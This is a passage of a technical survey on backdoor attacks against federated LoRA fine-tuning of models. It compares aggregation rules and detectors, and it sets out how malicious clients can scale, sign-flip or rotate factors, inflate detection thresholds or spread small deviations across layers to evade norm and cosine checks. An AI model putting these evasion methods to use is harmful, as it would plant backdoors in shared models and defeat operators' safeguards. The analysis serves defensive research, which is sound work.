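Both support the general point that a low-rank malicious update can survive when a system combines whole models or updates. They don't show how often an attack would succeed under FLoRA's cycle of stacking, merging and restarting, or whether FlexLoRA's compression would remove the malicious update.

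Dogani and colleagues come closer to testing this view. They recommend averaging complete updates when clients have different ranks. In a run without defenses, where only two of ten clients were malicious, the backdoor eventually worked on almost every triggered input. But they don't name the aggregation rule when describing that experiment, so it can't count as a test of product averaging.

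## How much influence each aggregation rule gives a malicious client

To compare the rules, suppose ten equally weighted clients train rank-1 updates to the same weight matrix. Eight honest clients submit B = b and A = aᵀ, so their update is baᵀ, which moves the output along b when the input lies along a. Two malicious clients want a trigger input v to move the output along a harmful direction u, so they submit B = u and A = vᵀ. All four vectors are unit vectors, with u orthogonal to b and v orthogonal to a. Under frozen-factor aggregation, the server fixes A at aᵀ for every client, so the malicious clients can choose only B, which they set to u.

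The table gives the global update as a sum of four pieces:

| Rule | baᵀ | bvᵀ | uaᵀ | uvᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Frozen A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stacking | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Product averaging, compressed to rank 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stacking multiplies each client's B by its own A, so the honest clients' product gets 80% of the weight and the malicious product gets 20%. Product averaging gives the same sum, but compressing that sum to rank 1 keeps only the stronger direction.

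Separate averaging produces an average B of 0.8b + 0.2u and an average A of 0.8aᵀ + 0.2vᵀ. Multiplying these gives weights of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the honest product, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the malicious one, and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each mixture of the two. The malicious product therefore has a fifth of the strength it has under stacking. Half of the 0.04 comes from multiplying one attacker's B by the other's A, so the figure depends on both attackers sending the same matrices.

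The mixtures, which no client submitted, don't help an attacker who wants a backdoor. The trigger v now produces mostly the ordinary output b. The ordinary input a also produces the harmful output u at a strength of 0.16, four times as much as the trigger does, so a server that tests the model on ordinary questions would have a fair chance of noticing the harmful output.

Separate averaging helps an attacker who only wants to do damage. If all ten clients were honest, the global update would be exactly baᵀ. The attack moves it 0.43 away from baᵀ under separate averaging, but only 0.28 under stacking or with A frozen.

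With A frozen, the trigger does nothing at all, because aᵀv = 0. The malicious clients can only attach the harmful output to ordinary inputs. (The example is kinder to the server than a real system would be. A real frozen A is random and has several rows, so part of almost any trigger gets through.)

### Scaling the malicious matrices

If the malicious clients multiply everything they send by c, the product of their A and B factors is multiplied by c² under stacking. Separate averaging also multiplies this product by c², but it multiplies the products of one malicious and one honest factor by only c. With A frozen, the malicious clients can scale only B, so their whole contribution is multiplied by c.

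| c | Stacking: uvᵀ | Separate averaging: uvᵀ | Separate averaging: each mixture | Frozen A: uaᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |

To add the malicious product at full strength, the attackers need c = 5 under separate averaging but only about 2.24 under stacking. Attackers with a combined weight of p need c = 1/p under separate averaging and c = 1/√p under stacking.

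Compression with a rank-1 SVD keeps only the stronger of the malicious product and the combined honest product. When c is above 2, the malicious product is stronger, so the SVD discards the contributions of all eight honest clients. Below that threshold, it discards the attack.

A norm limit on each factor restrains these attacks less under stacking than when A is frozen. If the server rejects any A or B more than twice as long as an honest one, the attackers can use c = 2. With A frozen, their product can then be twice the honest size, as the server presumably intended. Under stacking, it can be four times the honest size, which gives two malicious clients as much influence as the other eight. To hold the product to twice the honest size under stacking, the server would have to limit each factor to √2, or about 1.41, times the honest length. That would leave less room for honest clients'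 factors to vary, so checking the product itself may be easier.

Limits that depend on the uploads can also fail because malicious uploads can raise them. In the GAP experiments, Dong and colleagues set the norm threshold at 2.5σ, where σ measures the spread of the matrices. If the server calculates σ as the root-mean-square distance of all ten uploads from their mean, two malicious clients that send the same matrix can never be more than 2σ from the mean, however large the matrix is, because they increase σ along with their own distance. If they send different matrices that are equally far from the mean, the maximum is about 2.24σ. If the detector worked this way, its failure to flag GAP is weak evidence that GAP is stealthy.

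### What changes when clients start from the same factors

In FedIT, unlike in the example, the clients' factors are related because every client starts the round with the same B and A. Local training changes both, so client i returns B + δᵢ and A + εᵢ, where δᵢ and εᵢ are its changes.

*CFLoRA* multiplies out both rules in this form. With δ̄ and ε̄ for the weighted average changes, and pᵢ for client i's weight:

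- Separate averaging gives BA + δ̄A + Bε̄ + δ̄ε̄.
- Exact averaging gives BA + δ̄A + Bε̄ + Σ pᵢδᵢεᵢ.

The first three terms are the same. Subtracting the separate average from the exact one leaves

Σ pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄)(εᵢ − ε̄).

This is the covariance across clients between the changes in B and the changes in A. It is a product of two changes, so if local training changes each factor by about 1%, the covariance is about a hundred times smaller than the terms with only one change.

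The example looks very different with a shared start. Let every client begin with b and aᵀ. The honest clients make no further changes, while the two malicious clients add 0.1u to B and 0.1vᵀ to A. For the exact rule, take FedEx-LoRA, whose correction to W is exactly this covariance. After one round, the global updates are:

| Rule | baᵀ | bvᵀ | uaᵀ | uvᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging (FedIT) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
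| Exact averaging (FedEx-LoRA) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Frozen A | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Separate averaging and exact rules now both pass on the mixtures, because each malicious client's own product, (b + 0.1u)(a + 0.1v)ᵀ, already contains them. FedIT and FedEx-LoRA differ by only 0.0016, about 6% of the total malicious change. Freezing A makes a bigger difference because it removes one of the two mixtures completely.

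FLoRA is an exception because its clients start each round with new adapters whose B is zero. A malicious client in FLoRA only adds its weighted product to W, as in the first example.

### When the difference becomes large

Long local training is the most obvious cause. *FedEx-LoRA* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) measured the gap between separate and exact averaging on RoBERTa-large at rank 1. The gap was larger after ten local epochs (passes over the data) than after three, and larger in query matrices than in value matrices. It was smaller in deeper layers and shrank over successive rounds. *CFLoRA* warns that the error compounds from round to round. This is compatible with the shrinking gap, because errors can keep adding up while each new one gets smaller.

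Very different data also widens the gap. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who proved the convergence results for both rules, each client held images of only one handwritten digit. They kept the total amount of training constant and varied how many epochs clients trained between exchanges. These are the best accuracies at the highest rank they tested:

| Local epochs | Separate averaging | Product averaging |
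|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.79% | 87.36% |
| 5 | 57.62% | 70.95% |
| 10 | 42.57% | 54.91% |

With one local epoch, product averaging and separate averaging gave nearly the same accuracy. With five or ten, product averaging was 12 to 13 percentage points more accurate, though it also lost a lot of accuracy. Its advantage depended on having enough rank. At a tenth of the rank and one local epoch, compression reduced its accuracy to 20.22%, while separate averaging still reached 83.24%.

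For honest clients, the gap often shrinks without intervention. In their work on parallel one-rank adaptation, Zhang and colleagues found that corresponding rank-1 pieces from different clients became more alike during training, which reduces the covariance. A malicious client doesn't have to send pieces that resemble the others.

A malicious client can even cause a large covariance without changing its complete update. Suppose eight clients send B and A, and two malicious clients send −B and −A. All ten products are BA, so exact averaging gives BA. Separate averaging shrinks each factor to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its proper size, so the global update becomes 0.36BA, a loss of nearly two thirds.

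Such rewriting can severely reduce accuracy even when the clients' data is honest. In an experiment in *FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each client applied its own random rotation to its factors before sending them, which left the product of each client's factors unchanged. Accuracy on the three-way MNLI test fell to 31.8%, about what guessing would give. It was 87.6% when the clients instead rotated their factors to match the previous global ones.

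Matching the factors also reduced FedIT's aggregation error 9- to 27-fold on five language tasks. With three clients, this raised average accuracy from 87.1% to 89.3%. Reducing the error didn't always improve accuracy, though. On QNLI, the error fell about fifteenfold but accuracy stayed at 92.6%. The average gain was larger with 50 clients, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.3%.

In FedRot-LoRA, the clients rotate their own factors, so a malicious client could skip that step. The server could do the rotation instead, since it has both factors and needs only an SVD of a small r × r matrix for each client and layer. That would undo the sign flip above, at least when the rank is even. At odd ranks, a complete reversal would require a reflection, which the method doesn't allow. Rotation also doesn't change the product of a client's factors, so it wouldn't make a harmful product any less harmful.

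*CFLoRA* removes the covariance. In each round, the server chooses which columns of B the clients may train, and they train only the rows of A that those columns don't multiply, so a change to B never multiplies a change to A made in the same round. If the server ignores everything outside the permitted rows and columns, a malicious client's influence in one round grows by a factor of c rather than c². The client could still put v into a row of A in one round and u into the matching column of B in a later one.

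Exact aggregation doesn't guarantee better learning. On language tasks with equal ranks, *CFLoRA* averaged 79.7% accuracy and FedIT 76.7%, but two other exact methods, FLoRA and RoLoRA, scored below FedIT, at 76.0% and 75.5%.

### Does recomposition amplify attacks?

Dong and colleagues argue that multiplying the averaged factors, which they call recomposition, "introduces amplification effects that cannot be captured by per-matrix validation". They add that the global update keeps a component in the malicious direction even when few clients are malicious.

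Separate averaging gives the product of the attackers' own LoRA factors less weight in the global update than exact averaging does. If attackers hold a tenth of the total weight, their product is scaled by 0.01 under separate averaging and by 0.1 under stacking. But when clients start from shared factors and change them only slightly, most of the malicious effect comes from terms that are identical under both rules.

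There is a better argument for amplification. Suppose the two malicious clients in the first example send B = 5u and A = 0. Their complete update is zero, so an exact rule adds nothing harmful. Separate averaging gives

(0.8b + u)(0.8a)ᵀ = 0.64baᵀ + 0.8uaᵀ.

The harmful output is now stronger than the honest one, although neither attacker submitted a harmful product. A server that checked only the products would find no contribution from either attacker.

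This attack needs an A and a B that are far from the honest ones, but GAP keeps its matrices within the honest range. If that range extends 0.1 from the mean for both factors, two attackers out of ten can contribute at most 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the covariance, but they can shift each average factor by about 0.02, ten times as much. So an attacker can hardly exploit the covariance while keeping both factors inconspicuous in the same round.

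Over many rounds, the malicious product does grow quickly. Continue the shared-start example for 50 rounds, with the attackers adding the same small changes each time and the honest clients never correcting them:

| Rule | baᵀ | bvᵀ | uaᵀ | uvᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging (FedIT) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact averaging (FedEx-LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Frozen A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under FedIT, the malicious product has grown from 0.0004 to 1, or 2,500-fold in 50 rounds. That could fairly be called amplification, but FedEx-LoRA has it too, and its malicious product is slightly larger. The cause is that clients keep training the same two factors from round to round, so small changes build up in both and then multiply. Replacing separate averaging with an exact rule won't prevent this if the factors carry over. Freezing A will. (Honest training would normally push back, so real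 growth should be slower.)

The amplification claim is therefore too broad. Separate averaging gives extra influence to a client that sends unusual factors, and it can increase general damage when the clients' factors are unrelated. It doesn't strengthen a cautious attack that stays close to the shared starting point, as GAP is intended to do.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the same attack, with the same budget and detector, against all of these rules. Comparing FedIT with FedEx-LoRA would be most informative, because both start clients from the same averaged factors and differ only in whether the server adds the covariance to W. If recomposition amplifies attacks, the same attacker should succeed more often under FedIT.

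Comparing FedIT with FLoRA would be less conclusive because FLoRA also restarts the adapters, so an attack might fail simply because the model learns less of everything. When Singhal and colleagues tested restarts on RoBERTa-base with exact aggregation, the average score on six language tasks was 53.5, compared with 84.4 for FedEx-LoRA. FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA and FlexLoRA should be included too, but each also needs a run without attackers to measure how much honest clients can learn.

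The attack should have the same goal under every rule, such as making a fixed trigger produce a chosen answer. The attacker should know which rule is in use and optimise its upload for that rule, because reusing an upload designed for FedIT would make the other rules look safer than they are.

Li and colleagues provide a starting point for the budget. Their attackers see the broadcast model but not the honest clients' data, and may upload any finite numbers as long as the total deviation of their LoRA weights from the global ones stays below a limit ε. A comparison across rules needs two such limits:

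- A limit on how far the client's product may move from the global product. This gives every rule the same measure of harm submitted.
- A limit on how far each trainable factor may move. Without it, an attacker under separate averaging could send −B and −A, which leaves the product unchanged, and cancel part of the global update without using any of its budget.

Both limits should be multiples of the typical honest change in that round, because the size of honest changes depends on the learning rate. In one FedRot-LoRA test, the best learning rate was 0.02 for FedIT and 0.0005 for RoLoRA, so the same fixed limit could be loose under one rule and very tight under the other.

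The detector should examine each client's change in the product BA, since that change exists under every rule. Its threshold should flag the same share of honest clients under each rule, say 5%. Running the detector again on A and B separately would test whether the choice of input matters. FedSA-LoRA would need its own test, because its server never receives B and so can't compute the product.

The results should include the attack success rate with and without the trigger, accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the size of the covariance relative to the whole update. Each rule would need to be tested with several random seeds, at both one and ten local epochs. Based on the algebra, FedIT and FedEx-LoRA should differ little with one epoch. The covariance may be large enough after ten epochs to make their results differ, but the algebra doesn't show which would be easier to attack.

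## Whether checking A and B separately can replace checking their product

Checking A and B separately is simpler than checking their product because the server can measure the factors as received, but it can raise false alarms and miss attacks. Many different pairs of factors have the same product, so a harmless update can have unusual factors. Two ordinary-looking factors can also have a very unusual product, so a malicious update can pass both checks.

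### Equivalent factors

The pairs (B, A) and (BR, R⁻¹A) have the same product for any invertible r × r matrix R, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. Such pairs are equivalent factors. At rank 1, R is a single number, so a client can multiply B by 4 and divide A by 4 without changing its complete update, BA.

Suppose a and b are columns of length 1, and three clients send these factors:

| Client | B | A | BA |
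|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client 1 | b | aᵀ | baᵀ |
| Honest client 2 | 4b | ¼aᵀ | baᵀ |
| Malicious client | 4b | aᵀ | 4baᵀ |

The two honest clients submit the same change to the model, but client 2's B is four times as long as client 1's, so a norm threshold on B might flag client 2. The malicious client sends client 2's B with client 1's A, which makes its product four times too large. A check that looks at one factor at a time cannot reject this update without also rejecting something an honest client sent.

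Replacing one client's factors with others that have the same product also changes the result of separate averaging. If both honest clients send b and aᵀ, the global update is baᵀ. If client 2 instead sends 4b and ¼aᵀ, the averages are 2.5b and 0.625aᵀ, and the global update becomes about 1.56baᵀ. Chen and colleagues object to averaging raw factors for this reason in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*.

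A malicious client could do this on purpose. Suppose nine of ten clients send b and aᵀ, and the tenth sends 100b and aᵀ/100. All ten products are baᵀ, so the tenth client passes a product check. But the averages are 10.9b and 0.901aᵀ, which makes the global update almost ten times too large. A norm threshold on B would catch this attacker. A server that averages the factors separately therefore has to check both the factors and the product. Under stacking or exact product averaging, the choice between equivalent factors doesn't affect the global update, so the server should check the product.

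Honest clients probably don't differ much in scale under FedIT, because they all start each round from the same factors. In one FedRot-LoRA experiment, each client rescaled its factors to match the previous global ones, and accuracy on MNLI was 86.5%, compared with 86.6% without rescaling. If honest scales already agree, a client whose A and B are oddly scaled deserves suspicion even when their product is normal.

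Rescaling also affects later training. If B is four times as large, A's next gradient is too. *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) proves that an earlier training method, Spectron, takes different steps when the factors are only rescaled, because it sets its step size from their norms. A security limit based on factor norms has the same weakness.

### What limits on A and B guarantee

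Factor checks do limit the size of an attack. Suppose the server broadcasts B and A, and a client returns B + δ and A + ε. The product then changes by δA + Bε + δε. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so

‖change in BA‖ ≤ ‖δ‖‖A‖ + ‖B‖‖ε‖ + ‖δ‖‖ε‖.

If A and B both have norm 1 and the server lets each change by at most 0.1, the product can change by at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. This limit also holds for the global update under separate averaging, since the average of changes of at most 0.1 is also at most 0.1. Checking only the product doesn't guarantee this limit, as the client that sent 100b shows.

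The bound doesn't restrict the direction of the change. If an honest client's changes are δ and ε, a malicious client can send −δ and −ε, which have the same norms but reverse the change to the product, except for the small term δε.

The norms of δ and ε also don't determine how much the product changes. With B = b and A = aᵀ, increasing both factors by 10% increases the product by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), while increasing B by 10% and reducing A by 10% reduces the product by only 1% (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

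*PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for private LoRA training, gives an exact formula for the main part of the change. In the notation used here, it is

‖δA + Bε‖² = tr(δᵀδ·AAᵀ) + tr(BᵀB·εεᵀ) + 2 tr(δᵀB·εAᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term is positive when the two changes reinforce each other and negative when they cancel. A server that checks A and B separately never calculates it.

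Fixed factor limits also become more permissive during training. B starts at zero, so a change of size ε in A has little effect on the product at first, but a change of the same size has much more effect once B has grown. To keep the limit on the product constant, the server would have to tighten its limits on δ and ε as the factors grow.

Under frozen-factor aggregation, checking B alone can replace checking the product. If every client uses the same A₀ and its rows are orthonormal, a change δ to B has the same norm as the resulting change δA₀ to the product, and the cosine between two clients' changes to B equals the cosine between their changes to the product. Both results almost hold for FFA-LoRA's random A₀, apart from a constant scale.

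### The cost of checking the product

Dong and colleagues warn that checking the product "negates part of the efficiency gains" of LoRA, but they also acknowledge that low-rank algebra makes reasoning about the product feasible. The algebra is short, and checking the product this way takes little computation.

The squared norm of any matrix M is tr(MᵀM), and a trace stays the same when the first matrix in a product moves to the end. With M = BA, this gives

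‖BA‖² = tr(AᵀBᵀBA) = tr(BᵀB·AAᵀ).

BᵀB and AAᵀ are each r × r. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix at rank 16, calculating both takes 2 × 16 × 16 × 4096, or about 2.1 million, multiplications, and the final trace takes another 256. Forming BA takes 4096 × 4096 × 16, or about 268 million, which is 128 times as many. The server also stores 512 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The inner product of two clients' updates, which a cosine check needs, works the same way:

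⟨BᵢAᵢ, BⱼAⱼ⟩ = tr(BᵢᵀBⱼ·AⱼAᵢᵀ).

Researchers already use these formulas for other purposes. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses the small matrices to measure how evenly an update spreads over its directions, without forming the full matrix. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses the inner product to compare LoRA updates across a whole model. The comparison includes each update's scaling constant α/r, which a server would also need to include if clients used different constants.

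The two formulas together give the squared distance between updates:

‖BᵢAᵢ − BⱼAⱼ‖² = ‖BᵢAᵢ‖² + ‖BⱼAⱼ‖² − 2⟨BᵢAᵢ, BⱼAⱼ⟩.

*CLASP* (2026) uses this distance to train adapters for an image generator. In federated learning, a server could use it to run Krum on complete updates. A norm threshold needs only the first formula, and a cosine check divides the inner product by the two norms. In the three-client example, the two honest clients have a cosine of 4 × ¼ = 1, so the server would correctly treat them as identical. The malicious client would have a norm of 4.

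Comparing ten clients requires ten norms and 45 inner products, or about 115 million multiplications per weight matrix. That is less than half the number needed to form one client's product. Forming the products would make the whole comparison take about 31 times as many multiplications for ten clients, but only about ten times as many for a hundred, because the server can form each product once and reuse it.

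With FedIT, the server has to inspect each client's change in the product, not the whole product. It can write the change as δ(A + ε) + Bε, which is the product of two stacks of rank 32:

[δ B][A + ε ; ε].

Doubling the rank quadruples the multiplications needed for each norm or inner product to about 8.4 million, still a thirty-second of the number needed to form BA. The server could instead apply the distance formula to the client's product and the global one. This takes less computation, but when the two products are nearly equal, rounding errors can exceed the difference between them.

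If checking the product takes so few computing resources, its reputation for needing many may come from how people write the software. In *Scaling DoRA*, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026) studied a LoRA variant that needs the length of each row of W + BA. Every major framework they surveyed calculated these lengths by forming BA in full, which took about 512 MB of temporary memory for one layer with 8,192 inputs and an adapter of rank 384. Their own version calculates the same lengths using the factors B and A instead of their full product.

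Some defences do need the full product. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry across clients, and the result may no longer have low rank. Take three rank-1 updates:

- Client 1's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- Client 2's rows are (0, 0) and (0, 1).
- Client 3's rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1).

The median has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its rank is 2. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the median could have a rank in the thousands, so the server would have to compress it before sending it as a small adapter.

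Taking the median of each factor keeps the rank low but isn't safe. In the example with 4b, the median of b, 4b and 4b is 4b, and the median of aᵀ, ¼aᵀ and aᵀ is aᵀ. Their product is 4baᵀ, the malicious client's update, even though two of the three clients were honest. Krum avoids both problems because it keeps one client's update whole. Any defence that only assigns weights to clients' products also avoids them, since stacking can represent the weighted sum.

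### What product checks miss

A product with a normal norm and direction can still contain a backdoor. Suppose honest clients send baᵀ and a malicious client sends baᵀ + 0.2uvᵀ, where v is the trigger and u is the harmful output. All four are unit vectors, with u orthogonal to b and v orthogonal to a. The malicious update is only 2% longer than the honest ones, and its cosine with them is 0.98. Honest clients with different data would usually differ more than this.

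*MARS* (2025), a backdoor defence for federated learning, scores the parts of each client's model for signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to have higher scores, but in different places, so Euclidean and cosine distances don't reliably group them together. MARS therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares the sizes of the scores regardless of their position. So even if a LoRA server calculates cosine correctly, it may be the wrong measure to use.

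Checking one layer at a time can also miss an attack spread across many layers. Suppose a model has 64 adapted weight matrices, honest clients typically deviate from the average by 0.05 in each, and the server allows up to 0.1. An attacker that deviates by 0.09 in every matrix passes all 64 checks, but its deviation across the whole model is √64 × 0.09 = 0.72, compared with 0.4 for a typical honest client. The server can calculate this total with little computation by adding the squared distances from all the matrices and taking the square root.

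However, a check on the total deviation can miss an attack on a single layer. If the attacker deviates by 0.3 in one matrix and by the usual 0.05 in the others, its total is only about 0.5, but the check on that matrix detects it. The server therefore needs to check both the total and each matrix.

*FedSurrogate* (2026) works on full-model updates and compares clients on a small set of critical layers. The server selects these layers after measuring how much client updates differ in direction within each layer, then groups clients by their updates to the selected layers. When it confirms that a client is malicious, it replaces that client's critical layers with those of a similar trusted client. A LoRA version would have to replace A and B together, because replacing only one would create a product that no client had submitted and the server had not checked.

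Even a whole-model distance treats the layers' effects as additive. But each layer processes the output of earlier ones, so distances between updates can't rule out that small changes in several layers combine into a large effect on a particular input.

### How secure aggregation blocks individual checks

Secure aggregation hides each client's upload from the server, usually with masks. One client adds a random matrix to its upload and another subtracts the same matrix, so the masks cancel when the server adds the uploads. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this protects only confidentiality and doesn't stop clients from submitting adversarial updates. Secure aggregation also disables Krum, medians and similar checks, which is why Dogani and colleagues designed IndexGuard to work from reported positions.

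Secure aggregation suits rules that need only a sum. The table shows what each client would have to upload for one 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16:

| Rule | Sum the server needs | Numbers per upload |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging (FedIT) | A and B | 131,072 |
| Frozen A (FFA-LoRA) | B | 65,536 |
| Alternating factors (RoLoRA) | A or B | 65,536 |
| Shared A, private B (FedSA-LoRA) | A | 65,536 |
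| Product averaging (FlexLoRA) | BA | 16,777,216 |
| Stacking (FLoRA) | None: it needs each client's block | Not compatible |

Product averaging is compatible with masking in principle, but a masked product no longer has low rank, so clients would have to upload every entry, making uploads 128 times as large as FedIT's. FedEx-LoRA has the same problem because its correction depends on the sum of the products.

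*FLoRG* (2026) may offer a more efficient way to get an exact average. It replaces the two LoRA factors with a single low-rank Gram matrix (a matrix multiplied by its own transpose), so the server averages one matrix per client and creates no cross terms. Because the server needs only a sum, the design should be compatible with secure aggregation.

With a frozen A, the server can calculate the exact sum of the clients' products and check its size and direction. But it can't identify which client caused an unusual sum, and a single attacker among many honest clients may barely change the sum.

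Zero-knowledge proofs can restore some individual checks while the uploads stay hidden. *Armadillo* (2025) combines secure aggregation with proofs that no entry exceeds a limit. For LoRA, the norm bound turns such limits on A and B into a limit on how far the global product can move. This limit is loose because a factor with 65,536 entries, each no larger than τ, can have a norm as high as 256τ, while an honest change with only a few large entries has a much smaller norm.

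Proving a limit on the product would be harder. The formula for ‖BA‖² takes about 2.1 million multiplications per weight matrix, while squaring every entry of A and B takes 131,072. Proving an update's direction is also difficult. *VFEFL* (2025) avoids cosine similarity because simple zero-knowledge proofs don't handle it well, and instead uses inner products with a model that the server trains on a small clean dataset.

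LoRA's structure could make that kind of proof much cheaper. If the server publishes a reference update B₀A₀, client i would have to prove the value of

tr(BᵢᵀB₀·A₀Aᵢᵀ).

The two matrices in the trace each multiply a secret factor by a public one. Only the 256 multiplications in the final trace involve two secret numbers, and these are usually the expensive ones in a proof. (This is a calculation from the formula. The client would also have to prove that it used the same factors in its masked upload.)

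In *SRFed* (2026), the server can calculate inner products between each client's encrypted layers and the global model's, then group clients by the results without decrypting their updates. This would work directly for B when A is frozen, because the inner product of BA with a public reference is then linear in B. When clients train both factors, that inner product requires multiplying secret entries of B by secret entries of A, which an encryption scheme built for ordinary inner products can't do.

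In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator proves to outsiders that it correctly calculated the cosine similarities, excluded clients and weighted the rest, without revealing the updates or how many clients it rejected. This guards against a server that applies its own checks dishonestly, but it doesn't by itself let a server inspect updates that secure aggregation hides from it.

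### What rotation alignment changes

In FedRot-LoRA, each client rotates its factors A and B to match the previous global factors, without changing the product of A and B. The client matches A in odd rounds and B in even rounds.

Random rotations, which ruined accuracy in the FedRot-LoRA experiments, could be hard to detect because they change neither the product BA nor the norms of A and B. Norm thresholds and a cosine check on the products would both miss them. To catch them, the server would have to compare the directions of A and B.

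Alignment should also reduce false alarms when the server makes that comparison. Two honest clients can have very different factors even when their products are the same. Alignment removes some of this difference, so more of what remains comes from the updates themselves. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for accuracy and ran no detector, so nobody has measured this benefit.

The amount of alignment that gives the best accuracy may not be the best for detection. FedRot-LoRA can apply only part of each rotation, and it was most accurate at settings between 0.2 and 0.8, where 1 means full alignment. A server could inspect fully aligned copies of the factors and still average the partly aligned ones.

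Zhang and colleagues also tried using a randomly chosen client as the reference for alignment, and accuracy was about as good, at 95.4% on film reviews and 87.1% on MNLI. But with attackers present, that client might be malicious and send factors that give the others nothing useful to align to. The previous global factors are harder for one client to control.

Alignment doesn't replace a product check, because it changes neither a harmful product nor the scale difference between b and 4b. It may even help an attacker pass factor checks. Of all the rotated versions of a harmful update, alignment produces the one whose A or B is closest to the global factor, and therefore most likely to pass a distance check on that factor.

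## How client ranks affect what an attacker can inject

In the examples so far, every client's adapter had the same rank. A low rank might be an easy defence against backdoors, because a smaller adapter has less capacity to encode one. If ranks differ between clients, a malicious client with a high rank may control parts of the global adapter that few others train.

### Low rank delays a backdoor but can make it last longer

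Vuillod and colleagues tested low ranks in a 100-client study of how long backdoors survive. The clients fine-tuned a vision transformer with 85.9 million parameters to classify satellite images by land use. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and shrank any update above a size limit. The five malicious clients added a small red square to the images they poisoned and labelled them with a class of their choice. All clients in a run had the same rank, which was 2, 8 or 32.

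When attackers could act only in the first 30 rounds, low ranks made the attack less effective. By the end of the attack, the backdoor worked on 83% of triggered images at rank 2, 87% at rank 8 and 92% at rank 32. The backdoor also faded sooner at lower ranks. With A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger as the model changes, success stayed above 60% until round 400 at rank 32 but only until round 90 at rank 8.

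When the attackers had 200 rounds, the order reversed. These are the results for the red square:

| | Rounds needed for 95% attack success | Last round with success above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No LoRA | 29 | about 330 |
| Rank 32 | 30 | about 760 |
| Rank 8 | 32 | about 970 |
| Rank 2 | 53 | beyond 1,500, when training ended |

The reversal makes sense if a low-rank adapter learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor more slowly. At rank 32, the model took 6 rounds to reach 95% accuracy on clean images and 30 to reach 95% attack success. At rank 2, it took 12 and 53. A 30-round attack at rank 2 therefore stops while the model is still learning the backdoor, and a half-learned backdoor fades quickly. Without LoRA, a 40-round attack ended at 93.5% success and a 100-round attack at 99.8%, but the backdoor from the longer attack lasted more than three times as long.

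After 200 rounds, the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly at every rank. Slow learning then helped the attackers, because honest clients also took longer to overwrite the backdoor. After round 500, the model's parameters changed about one-fiftieth as much at rank 2 as they did without LoRA.

The size of the effect depends on the setting. On traffic signs, the backdoor lasted until round 699 at rank 32 and round 986 at rank 2. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were only 200 and 230. (The CIFAR-10 figure without LoRA is 90, which would mean that the backdoor faded while the attackers were still active. Those figures may count from the end of the attack instead.)

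With two attackers instead of five, rank made almost no difference to how long the backdoor lasted on the satellite images. It lasted until round 577 at rank 32 and round 589 at rank 2. At rank 2, the two attackers needed 186 of their 200 rounds to reach 95% success.

The clients probably trained more than the adapters. At rank 2 they trained 81,400 parameters, but adapters on the query and value matrices of this model account for only 73,728. The rest matches the size of an ordinary output layer for ten classes. If the clients did train such a layer, the attackers could also change it, and it had no rank limit and stayed the same size in every LoRA run.

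### Resetting part of the adapter

Vuillod and colleagues also tested whether backdoors fade faster if 1% of the numbers in A and B are reset to their starting values every five rounds, so that the whole adapter resets once every 500 rounds. Honest clients then retrain those numbers on clean data. At rank 2, this removed the backdoor within a few hundred rounds and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

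(The appendix describes the reset as 1% of the columns of one factor and 1% of the rows of the other, along the rank dimension. At rank 2 there are only two of each, so the reset presumably runs along the long side of each matrix.)

The reset helps only after the attackers have left, because while they still take part, they can retrain the same parameters on poisoned data. It wouldn't help with FLoRA, which already restarts the whole adapter every round, because the poison there is in W, which the reset doesn't change.

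### Rank in ordinary, non-federated training

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning did, but was more vulnerable to flipped labels. To resist backdoors, they recommend setting the rank as low as performance allows.

In Liang and colleagues' theory, rank has its effect through the matrix AᵀA in LoRA's kernel. If a layer has k inputs and the entries of A start with variance σ², AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, each about kσ². The usual starting variance is 1/(3k), so at rank 8, a layer with 1,024 inputs has eight nonzero eigenvalues of about 1/3. Full fine-tuning replaces AᵀA with the identity matrix, which has 1,024 eigenvalues of 1. They conclude that poisoned examples change a LoRA model less than a fully fine-tuned one.

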